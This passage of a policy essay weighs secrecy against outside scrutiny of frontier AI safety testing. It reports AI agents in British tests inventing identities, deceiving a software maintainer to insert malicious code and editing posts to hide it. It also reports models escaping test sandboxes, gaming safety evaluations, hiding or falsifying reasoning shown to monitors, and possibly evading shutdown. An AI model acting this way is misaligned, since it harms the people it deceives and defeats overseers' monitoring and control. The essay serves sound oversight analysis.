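Part of Aschenbrenner's reasoning was that a country with a secure lead can use some of it to make its systems safe, whereas a country whose rival has stolen its work will feel unable to slow down. Representative George Whitesides, a California Democrat, made much the same point in Johnson's *bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (2026), saying that each month without theft gives more time to build safeguards.

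Most of the items on Aschenbrenner's list are security measures, such as guards, vetting and isolated networks. A developer could adopt all of them and still publish its test results. Withholding those results from reviewers is a separate decision that needs its own justification.

### Theft of weights and training methods

A model's weights are a computer file. Anyone who copies the file can run the model without paying for the research or training, and can retrain it to remove its safeguards. Someone who steals training methods still needs chips and data, but can skip the experiments that showed which ideas work.

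*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at the research organization RAND, described what it would take to stop thieves from copying a model's weights. It identified 38 ways to attack and proposed five security levels, each defined by the strongest attack that a system at that level should probably withstand.

| Security level | Attack it should withstand | Rough scale of the attack |
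|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Opportunistic attacks by professionals | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

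According to SecurityWeek, the report judged that developers probably could not secure future models that interact with the internet using the methods of 2024.

In July 2026, RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) applied the same approach to training methods and design know-how, and listed 44 ways to attack them. Know-how is harder to protect than weights because it is spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads, and a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of it. In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directed the security agencies to form partnerships with willing companies within 120 days. The agencies may share threat intelligence, help vet staff and strengthen data center security.

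AI companies have had technical know-how stolen. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Ding had copied files about Google's AI chips and supercomputers while secretly working with technology companies in China. The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and taken details from employees' technical discussions, but had not reached the systems where the company builds its models.

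Rivals can also copy a model without breaking in. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on the answers and reasoning of a stronger one. Anthropic said in February 2026 that the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for 16 million exchanges with its Claude model (Defense One, 2026). In July, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of using Anthropic's Fable model to develop Kimi K3. At the end of September, OpenAI described a "coordinated" campaign tied to Moonshot. The next day, Cairncross said that China's strategy of following fast "relies quite a bit on distillation efforts", and that companies had to protect technology while they were still developing it (Starks, *National cyber director*, 2026).

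Representative Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, told Johnson that distillation lets a rival stay six to twelve months behind American companies for 5 to 10% of what they spend. This is a politician's estimate, and Kratsios conceded in an April memo that the copies do not fully match the originals, according to The Signal's *US warns of ‘industrial-scale’ efforts by China to extract AI technology* (2026). He also warned in the memo that copiers can deliberately strip out security protocols, as ASIS International, an association of security professionals, noted.

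All this is good evidence for better security, but much weaker evidence for keeping safety findings from reviewers. Distillation works through the product that developers sell to the public, so a company that can open 24,000 accounts has little need of an auditor's report, and withholding the report would not block its access. The bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced in April relies on publicity. It would create a public list of the entities responsible and authorize sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. Weights are protected mainly by limits on access. Withholding information matters most for training methods, which a reviewer could memorize.

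Defenders of secrecy can reply that each outside reviewer adds people and computers that an attacker could exploit. An accident at Meta shows the risk. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet during a cybersecurity test and broke into another company's systems because Irregular, an outside testing firm, had misconfigured the test. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, co-wrote RAND's report on securing weights (Irregular, *Securing AI Model Weights*), so even specialists make such mistakes. But keeping the results secret would not have prevented this accident, whereas better control of the test environment would have done so.

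### Test reports as a guide for attackers

A detailed test report could help an attacker choose a model, a target and a way around the model's safeguards. Suppose a report showed that a model is unusually good at finding flaws in one type of industrial software, and that its filters fail when a user splits a request into small steps. An attacker who read it could skip weeks of trial and error. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes the worry that published cyber benchmarks could give attackers a roadmap.

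The June order responded partly to a model with such skills. Anthropic's Mythos, released in April 2026, can find security flaws in software used by banks, hospitals and utilities, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. By the day of the order, Anthropic said the model had found thousands of flaws. Mythos can also help write code that exploits them, which shortens the time an attacker needs (SiliconANGLE, 2026). In his letter ordering the June suspension of Anthropic's models, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited the danger that Chinese and Russian intelligence services could use them, according to Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026).

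Defenders need time to repair the flaws such models find, and hurrying can cause problems. Otto reported that administration officials blamed a series of technology outages in the fall on the race to fix flaws that AI had uncovered. Security researchers have long dealt with this problem through coordinated disclosure. They tell the software's maker about a flaw privately and publish the details after a repair or a deadline, often 90 days. This custom supports keeping unrepaired flaws secret, along with working methods of getting past safeguards. It also sets an end date for the secrecy, which the government's testing rules do not.

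The argument's weak point is that capable attackers can test the models themselves. The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, points out that state-aligned hackers already use frontier models to automate attacks, and that researchers have reproduced Mythos-style reasoning about software flaws with open-weight models. The government's framework exempts open-weight models. Cairncross said at Black Hat that he wanted American open-source models to become the preferred choice of "planet Earth".

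Keeping model details secret can also leave defenders uninformed. Budd argued in his June letter that CAISI's published tests had shown the weaknesses of Chinese models and how they compare with American ones. An American hospital choosing a cheap foreign model could use that information.

Defenders of secrecy can answer that most attackers are not state agencies and will not repeat weeks of expert testing, so withholding a method still stops some of them. This argument is convincing for step-by-step details but much less so for general findings, since Anthropic itself had said publicly that Mythos could find thousands of flaws.

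### Gaming a published test or threshold

A developer that knows the test questions can train its model on them to inflate its score. When the test measures a dangerous skill, the developer benefits from a low score, and could train the model to fail those particular questions while remaining capable of similar tasks. A developer could also keep its model just below a published threshold. SB 53 sets its threshold for frontier models at 10^26 training operations, so a developer could stop at 9 × 10^25 and avoid the law's duties for those models.

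In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) looked for such inflation by writing roughly a thousand new problems in the style of a well-known public test. Some models did up to 8% worse on the new problems, which suggests they had partly memorized the old ones. The leading models of the time showed little drop.

Volkswagen's emissions fraud is a famous precedent outside AI for deliberately cheating on a test. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency found that the company had programmed diesel cars to recognize the official emissions test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen could do this because it knew exactly how the test worked. But outside researchers, including a team at West Virginia University, had exposed the discrepancy by measuring emissions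 on ordinary roads.

The government's secrecy about its AI framework has so far mostly affected people who don't train models. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, the companies with the most reason to game the rules, commented on a draft before officials completed it. The companies didn't get to keep much, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) found that even those in the process were essentially working from memory in September. But researchers outside the process have seen nothing, while a company can take advantage of rules it remembers imperfectly.

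The reply is that the framework is separate from the classified benchmark. Officials may have shown the companies the rules for submitting a model but not the test questions. That would be sensible, and it would require little secrecy toward the public. Examiners routinely publish a syllabus and a grading scheme but not next year's questions. NSPM-11 itself directs the security agencies to standardize their AI testing methods and allows publication "where appropriate".

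Whether to keep the threshold secret is a harder question. A hidden threshold prevents a company from stopping just short of it, but honest developers also need to know whether it applies to them. According to Axios, companies want to know early whether the framework will cover models still in development. Nolan's source said that the framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". Keeping a vague standard secret does little to prevent gaming, and it makes the vagueness harder for outsiders to criticize.

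A developer can refuse a voluntary review, but executives consider an open refusal risky. A company might therefore prefer to evade review by quietly staying below the threshold, which is a reason to hide at least the exact figure.

### Confidentiality as the price of access

Testers learn most from a version of the model without its usual safeguards, and from things only the developer knows, such as failures its engineers cannot yet explain. The June order does not let the government demand any of this. If companies will cooperate only if testers agree to keep quiet, confidentiality lets people outside the company learn more than they otherwise would, although the public learns less.

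Five developers volunteered for CAISI's tests, which fits this argument. In October, Cairncross said at a Washington Post event that companies were working with CAISI on evaluation and guardrails, Starks reported. (By then, CyberScoop gave CAISI's name as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.) The law firm Wilson Sonsini warned clients that strong safeguards would be critical because the order puts a copy of an unreleased model in government hands. Nolan reported that the framework requires high-security environments and detailed access logs for models under review, and limits access even for employees.

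Those measures protect the model, while the promise not to publish protects the developer's candor, largely by keeping information secret. It is hard to tell how much more candid the promise makes developers, since companies also submitted models to CAISI while it was still publishing some of its results.

A British counterexample suggests that a government can test models without key safeguards and still publicly name them and disclose what they did. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with internet access and with key cyber safeguards switched off. The institute later disclosed that the models took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations, 17 of them by Mythos 5, Nolan reported. The models created fake identities on the software site GitHub and sent deceptive emails.

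A defender of confidentiality might answer that the institute could hardly keep quiet about an accident that had affected outsiders, and that developers could be less frank with it in the future. That is possible, but American companies also have reasons to cooperate that do not depend on secrecy. A source told Axios (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026) that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces".

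The case for confidentiality is therefore strongest for the unpolished internal judgments and model versions that developers share voluntarily, and weaker for accidents that harm other people. Yet the framework has no process for companies to publicly report real-world incidents that advanced models cause before release, according to Axios.

### Harmless facts that add up to a harmful one

Intelligence agencies use the term "mosaic theory" for the idea that a foreign service can combine small facts from many places to learn something no single source would have revealed. In 1985 the Supreme Court accepted a version of this reasoning in *CIA v. Sims*, which let the agency withhold apparently innocuous information that might help a foreign government identify the CIA's sources.

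The hydrogen bomb article that the government tried to stop in 1979 shows how minor details can together reveal a secret. Its author, Howard Morland, had no security clearance. He worked out the principle of the bomb from published material, visits to weapons plants and interviews with people who mostly told him things that seemed harmless. In January 2018 analysts noticed that a map of users' exercise routes published by the fitness company Strava showed the outlines of military bases in Syria and Afghanistan. Soldiers there had recorded their runs, none of which was much of a secret by itself.

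Something similar could happen with AI models. A test report might give a model's scores on ten kinds of hacking task, a conference paper might explain that the model's safety filter reads only its answers, and a customer guide might list the file types that the filter cannot open. Each document looks safe to publish on its own, but an attacker could combine them to learn which tasks to attempt and how to get the results past the filter. RAND's 2026 work supports the premise for training methods, which are scattered across many documents and people, but it does not measure how often anyone has reconstructed a method from public fragments.

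The mosaic theory has no natural limit, because almost any fact could be the missing piece. David Pozen (2005), in *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act*, objected that agencies can use it to make claims nobody can disprove. Someone requesting a document cannot show that it is harmless without seeing the other pieces, which only the agency may have. Locks and vetting cannot protect facts already in public documents, so the whole benefit has to come from withholding information. An official who applies the theory consistently will withhold a lot of useful safety research along with the few details that matter.

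Defenders of the mosaic argument can point out that AI has made the danger greater. A language model can read thousands of papers and manuals in an afternoon and look for connections that a team of analysts would have needed months to find. Defenders can also accept a limit, such as requiring an agency that makes a mosaic claim to name the other facts and explain what they reveal in combination. The agency would not have to do so in public, since judges in FOIA cases can examine withheld records privately.

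## The case for open outside scrutiny

People who want outsiders to examine frontier models want the government to publish the rules of its tests and, with the dangerous details removed, the results. They do not ask it to publish working attacks or a developer's training methods. They also want people who neither built the model nor plan to buy it to be free to test it and report what they find.

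Politicians and groups that agree on little else hold this view. Budd, a Republican, praised the NSA's expertise in his June letter and supported having the agency work with CAISI. But he also asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible", because open findings help later researchers and the organizations that design tests.

On August 3, 2026, Democratic Senators Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Chris Coons and Mark Kelly sent nine questions to six senior officials. They asked what standards the government uses to restrict a model, how a company can appeal, and whether independent experts may take part in the benchmarking. They wanted an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary.

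The senators mainly argued that businesses may build on Chinese models if they cannot predict when Washington will cut off an American one. They cited a July incident in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into another company's network. That company had to investigate with a Chinese model because American models refused to help. The example only partly supports the senators' case, because the refusals came from the developers' own safeguards, and a published framework would not necessarily have changed them.

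In September, 28 organizations led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology asked President Trump to release the framework. They ranged from the conservative group Americans for Prosperity to the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen. The signers accepted that officials might have to withhold some portions, but said the government must disclose the framework's standards, requirements and structure. Americans for Responsible Innovation had already joined AI safety and research leaders in asking for an independent investigation of the July break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

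### When the buyer is also the examiner

The federal government buys frontier models, tests them and influences when the public gets them, and these roles can conflict. The NSA director sets the threshold for special handling, while a presidential memo tells the security agencies to adopt the most advanced models quickly. An agency that wants a model soon has a reason to overlook a flaw that would delay it. The buyer and the public may also disagree about what counts as a flaw. A commander may value a model that rarely refuses requests, while a school or bank would want to know which harmful requests it accepts.

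An intelligence agency that discovers a way around a popular AI model's safeguards would have to choose between exploiting the weakness and getting it fixed. The NSA faced the same choice with a flaw in Microsoft Windows, which it kept quiet about for years because its own hackers were using it. After someone stole and published EternalBlue, the NSA's tool for exploiting the flaw, other attackers built it into WannaCry, the malicious program that disrupted British hospitals in May 2017. Microsoft had issued a fix two months earlier, but many organizations had not installed it.

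The NSA and the Pentagon will run these models on their own networks, so they have strong reasons to look for faults that could expose secrets or mislead analysts, but much less reason to look for harms to other people.

Secret criteria also make favoritism hard to detect. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner, who runs technology policy at the liberal Center for American Progress, imagined two abuses. The government could secretly give the Republican National Committee, but not the Democrats, early access to a new model before an election. It could also hold back one company's model while clearing one from a competitor in which the president's family had invested. Conner offered no evidence that either had happened, and he allowed that the June action against Anthropic's Mythos model may have been legitimate. But the administration was fighting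 Anthropic in court at the time, and without published criteria, outsiders cannot establish whether that dispute influenced the decision.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, pointed out that people may suspect cronyism whether the government approves a model or blocks it, which is a problem even for honest officials.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 is a good example. OpenAI said publicly in June that it was starting with a limited preview at the government's request, and Conner cites a July 8 report that the administration had approved a broad launch. Callahan reports in *GPT-5.6 Can Game Its Safety Evaluations. The Government Cleared It Anyway* that Britain's AI Security Institute and two private evaluators, METR and Apollo Research, had each found signs that the model thought about its safety tests and hid its behavior during them. Officials may have considered this problem and judged it manageable,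 but customers can't know that without seeing the officials' reasons.

Cato argues more broadly that evaluations exist to give the public a second opinion on a developer's claims, which a secret evaluation cannot do. This view is too narrow, because the government can still use a secret test to warn power companies and intelligence agencies about a dangerous model, which was a large part of the June order's purpose. But Cato is right that customers learn very little from a secret approval. Campus Technology pointed out that they will not know which tests the government ran, what counted as passing, or how one model compares with another.

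Cato accepts secrecy for details that could help someone carry out a cyberattack. It sees no justification for hiding the definition of a covered model, the criteria for judging one, or the meaning of "state of the art". It also asked whether people harmed by a model can still hold its developer liable if the developer made a false safety claim and the government approved the model anyway. The administration has not publicly answered.

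### The advantage of having read the rules

Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, argued that companies that know the review criteria can plan their training, security and release dates around them, while competitors that don't may spend money on the wrong precautions or learn late that their models need review. The White House had by then previewed the framework to a selected group of companies. Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, reported that the administration had generally excluded smaller and open-source developers from those conversations.

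The largest companies apparently helped shape the rules as well. Campus Technology, citing Politico, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google asked in their comments on the draft to be allowed to keep running A/B tests (comparisons of two versions of a model) during development. The White House agreed. The rule may be sensible, but smaller developers had no chance to ask for one that suited them.

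The advantage may be smaller than critics suggest. A White House official told Politico that the administration was talking to "many more" companies than those three, according to Fortune (2026). The framework also reportedly exempts open-weight models, so many of the excluded developers may have nothing to comply with. Yet they know about the exemption only from press reports, and in August officials were already considering ending it. A startup building a closed model close to the frontier probably has the most to lose, because it needs to know exactly where the threshold lies and is least likely to be told.

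### What outsiders have found

In three cases from 2025 and 2026, outsiders with very different kinds of access found something important. Many of these arguments would matter less if such findings were rare.

In February 2025, Betley, Tan and colleagues published *Emergent Misalignment*. They used OpenAI's paid retraining service, which was available to ordinary customers, to train GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws that the model did not mention to the user. The retrained model then behaved badly on subjects unrelated to code. On a set of selected questions, about 20% of its answers were harmful or hostile, including statements that AI should enslave humans. Training on secure code did not have this effect.

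The team found the same problem in open-weight models, so other researchers could repeat the experiment and look inside the models for a cause. The original paper also led the developer, OpenAI, to study the problem. In a June 2025 follow-up, its researchers identified internal activity associated with the bad behavior, which might serve as a warning sign, and found that a little more training on good examples largely reversed the behavior.

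Classification would not have prevented this discovery, because the team used a commercial product and its own data. But if military engineers had noticed the same effect while retraining a model on classified material, they could not have described it to most of the people able to explain it. The Pentagon benefits from open research like this because it also wants companies to adapt their models to specialized tasks, which could introduce the same problem by accident.

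**A cyber test with the filters off.** Britain's AI Security Institute had much deeper access for the July 2026 tests in which models tried to deceive people on GitHub. As a trusted partner, it could run seven models on simulated computer networks without their usual cyber filters. It had also given them internet access so they could download tools. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, a security monitor noticed data leaving a test system on July 28 through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped the tests within an hour, then traced the unauthorized actions to 10 of 122 runs.

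In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented identities to persuade one of them to approve the code, and, when someone challenged it, edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code. Another agent posted public messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same task, and later agents found and used the accounts it left behind.

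The institute found no resulting harm and acknowledged limits to what the incident proved. In some runs it had misconfigured the instructions, so the agent wrongly believed it could not solve the task by permitted means. The institute also could not tell when the agents understood that their targets were real. But some agents broke the rules even with correct instructions, and nobody had told them to deceive anyone.

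Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported the findings on August 4, a week after the alert. The same day, OpenAI disclosed that its outside tester, Irregular, had found a similar case. OpenAI's models had mistakenly received internet access during a test and broken into a real website with the same name as the fictional target.

The British institute announced changes to its own work, including tighter network controls and monitoring that can stop a running test. It was still investigating with Anthropic and OpenAI and announced no changes to their models. The main benefit therefore went to other evaluators, many of whom had used the same risky setup.

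Classification could have prevented this finding or kept it secret. Classified networks normally have no connection to the public internet, so an agent there would have had no real maintainer to deceive, and neither the incident nor the finding would have occurred. If testers had connected the system and seen the same behavior, the logs would have been government information, which American officials could have classified. Someone would still have needed to warn GitHub, but the government could have done that privately, and other evaluators might have gone on making the same mistake.

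METR has reviewed Anthropic's safety reports since 2025, when it saw unredacted drafts of a pilot risk report. Both the report and METR's review went through several revisions as a result. In May 2026, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support the company's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little catastrophic risk by automating research.

METR then looked at how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work, because a company whose models improve much faster has less time to make them safe. METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about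 twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

This differed in emphasis from what Anthropic had told the public. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the company's published August report said AI had not yet sped up its research by a factor of two. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. Only someone who had read both versions could have pointed this out. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

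Readers have to take much of this on trust because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). But METR had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. If the evidence had been classified, METR would have needed cleared staff and an official need to know before seeing it, and government approval before describing what was missing.

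### Models that outsiders never see

Unreleased models get the least scrutiny. On November 24, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported the views of more than two dozen people familiar with debates about the two companies' internal models. They said many employees no longer believed the strongest of these models could be released safely. Staff had found these models difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Some models hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them.

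Some employees thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted to stop training new models. The companies were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

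These accounts come from unnamed insiders, and outsiders have almost no way to check them. An academic cannot buy access to an unreleased model. The federal framework may not help much either, because its 30 days are counted back from the planned date of release to trusted partners, and a model the company keeps for itself has no such date.

Companies can use a model extensively before anyone outside sees it. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that Anthropic had Mythos Preview available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) quotes Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, as saying that external release is "no longer the important barrier for harm". Some evaluators therefore want outside testing to start during training.

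METR has shown that developers can allow such testing. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and the models' unedited reasoning. METR assessed the risk of a "rogue deployment", a group of AI agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the companies' agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment at the time but could not have made it hard to shut down. METR expected agents to become substantially better at preventing shutdown within months, and its testing predated the models that worried employees in November.

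### How much outsiders had to lose

A defender of secrecy can reply that outside scrutiny was already weak, so classification removes less than its critics claim. There is plenty of evidence that scrutiny was weak. Outside testers often have only black-box access, meaning they can send questions to a model and read its answers but cannot examine its workings. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds that even this access is at the developer's discretion and often goes wrong. Companies have replaced a model with a weaker version during busy periods without telling the testers, or updated it midway through a test and made the earlier results useless. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) found that evaluators typically get too little information and time.

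Money also limits outside evaluators. One evaluator told Axios that to test whether a model can exploit unpublished software flaws, his team would have to buy information about the flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, in a market where the Russian and North Korean governments also bid. The NSA can draw on its own knowledge of such flaws, so for this kind of test a secret government evaluation may well be better than anything an outsider could run.

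Outside evaluators also depend on the companies they examine. METR acknowledged in its report on the four developers that any of them could have withdrawn silently before approving the release of its private information, and that METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central to the assessment. It described the pilot as "not designed to provide robust accountability". Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too closely tied to AI companies to count as independent, noting that some of its staff have strong social ties to the companies' employees and that it shares a research center with some of them. Gyges added that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

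This reply is strong against the claim that private evaluators were watching frontier AI closely before June 2026. It is weaker as a defense of classification, because the terms of private access have been improving. Under an older agreement, Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), although it did neither. On October 15 the company announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. According to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026), the team has six members, who can publish their conclusions without a company veto.

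The White House has endorsed outside evaluation in principle. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Anthropic said it would not publish everything because some of the information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Evaluators are supposed to see that material and give the public their reasoned conclusions.

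Anthropic could still end this arrangement, and its redactions in November hid a great deal. But METR could negotiate what it published, and it got better terms than it had a year earlier. By contrast, a reviewer who wants classified test results has to sign a nondisclosure agreement prescribed by federal rules.

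## The case for security-cleared reviewers

As a compromise between secrecy and openness, qualified people from outside the developer would get security clearances and sign nondisclosure agreements in exchange for access to the classified material on a model's safety. They would then publish what they safely could. Supporters of these cleared reviewers agree with officials that some results need protection, and with critics that an agency should not be the only judge of its own tests.

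### Federal laboratories as assessors

*Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a Federation of American Scientists memo by Mingyan (Iris) Liu, proposes a way to do this under Executive Order 14409. Liu objects that the NSA both helps to set the classified threshold and decides which models pass it, with no outside technical check. The agency could mistakenly delay a harmless model at the developer's expense or let a dangerous one through without safeguards. Developers might also stay away from a voluntary program if they cannot see the tests or tell whether the government treats their competitors the same way.

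Liu would give the testing to federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs), laboratories that a nonprofit or university runs for a government sponsor. The memo names four: MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing, MIT Lincoln Laboratory, and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These centers already have cleared staff, secure buildings and experience with classified cyber work. Their sponsors limit the outside work they may accept, so an AI developer cannot become a paying customer that a center would want to please.

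The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* lays out the plan in five steps:

1. The agencies named in the order write the classified benchmarks.
2. A developer volunteers a model, the Defense Department assigns the job to a center, and the developer gives the center access directly.
3. The center tests the model on isolated computers and keeps complete logs.
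4. The center sends its sponsor a classified report on whether the model exceeds each threshold, falls short of it or remains undetermined.
5. The NSA director reads the report and decides whether the model is covered.

Liu's precedent is FedRAMP, the program that approves commercial cloud services for federal use. Independent assessors test a service and write a report, and an agency official then decides whether to accept the risk. But FedRAMP's security standards are public, so a cloud company can look up the rule it failed. An AI developer could not do that with a classified benchmark. The plan would give the NSA a second opinion, but none of its five steps produces a public report, so the public would learn nothing from it about a particular model.

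Liu suggests budgeting $30 million to $75 million for the first year and $20 million to $50 million a year after that, and calls these figures a starting point for a formal estimate. The centers would begin with 15 to 30 evaluations a year, so each evaluation would cost between $0.7 million and $3.3 million after the first year. The work would take 38 to 58 staff-years, less than 1% of the 6,053 that Congress lets the Defense Department assign to such centers annually. Liu considered CAISI for the job but thought its budget was too small for it to finish enough evaluations within the order's 30 days, and doubted that officials would move the work outside the national security agencies.

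In the other half of the plan, which is public, NIST would take comments and then publish criteria for trusted partners. A candidate would have to name a specific way it would use the model to protect critical infrastructure, show that it could keep the model secure, and log its use. Its commercial gain should be in proportion to the public benefit. Being a customer of the developer would not disqualify it but could not be the reason for choosing it.

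That last rule would matter in practice, because the government's filing in the Protect Democracy case suggests that officials picked partners from developers' customer lists. Liu points to an earlier failure of this kind. In 2021 CISA, the civilian cyber agency, founded a partnership with industry without publishing membership criteria, and at first filled it largely with big cloud and security companies. CISA's advisory committee later told the agency to explain how others could join. Liu wanted NIST's criteria in place before officials chose any partners, but they had been choosing them for more than three months by the time the memo appeared in October.

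### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Miles Brundage and 47 others, describes a system of private auditors who would see developers' confidential material and publish summaries or redacted reports. Its AI Assurance Levels (AALs) grade an audit by how much readers can rely on its conclusions. Brundage's group acknowledges that its cost estimates are rough.

| Level | Access | What the audit should catch | What could still escape it | Length and cost |
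|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Questions to several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | Dangerous skills that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Any deliberate concealment; undisclosed systems | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Some view of the model's internals; samples of logs and training data; computing records; staff interviews | Sloppy practice; selective reporting of good results | Long-running concealment; problems in areas not sampled | Months; about $1 million or more |
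| AAL-3, high | Full access to every model and its training data; authority to examine any decision | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Years; several million dollars annually |
| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident records; hardware checks; short-notice inspections by several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Continuous; several million dollars annually |

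In January 2026 the group recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. It considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible at the time, but thought heavy investment might make both possible in 2027. METR's first reviews of Anthropic's risk reports were at about AAL-1. This autumn METR spent eleven weeks at the company, where it interviewed staff and used internal data on computing. That work looks closer to AAL-2, although it dealt with a single question.

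Brundage's group mentions security clearances only at AAL-4, where auditors may need the government's help to see national security information. A developer with defense contracts would face the problem at a lower level. The group worries that auditors will check a company's best-known product and miss a riskier version made for one customer. A version trained on classified military material could be one. Auditors at AAL-3 are supposed to examine everything, but without clearances they would have to leave that version out.

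The group wants auditors to draw an unfavorable conclusion when a company withholds something without adequate reason. But a developer has an adequate reason if the law forbids it to share a file, so the auditor could only report that it had not seen the file.

### The British institute

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the science department, is the best working example of a body that has privileged access and also publishes. It has issued broad findings since December 2025, when its first public overview brought together two years of tests (*Frontier AI Trends report factsheet*, 2025).

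On December 2, 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* described tests the institute had run before models were released. Developers often use one AI system to watch another by reading its actions and written reasoning. The institute concluded that several of the properties that make this possible are weakening. The technical report behind the announcement, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), reported that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected. Readers could compare this with the institute's May forecast, which drew on 25 expert interviews and is summarized in AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*

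The institute published this even though it was unwelcome news for the developers whose cooperation it needs. However, it identified one model only by the codename DERWENT and did not say who made it, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report. A business customer can therefore learn of the trend without learning whether it affects the product on its own computers.

The institute was also open about its own mistakes. After its agents deceived real people during tests in July, it paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. In October, AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explained what the institute had changed before resuming most of its work. It had put in place the controls announced in August and reconsidered how it designed its tests. The National Cyber Security Centre, part of Britain's counterpart to the NSA,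 helped with that rethinking, and the institute was still able to publish its account despite an intelligence agency's involvement.

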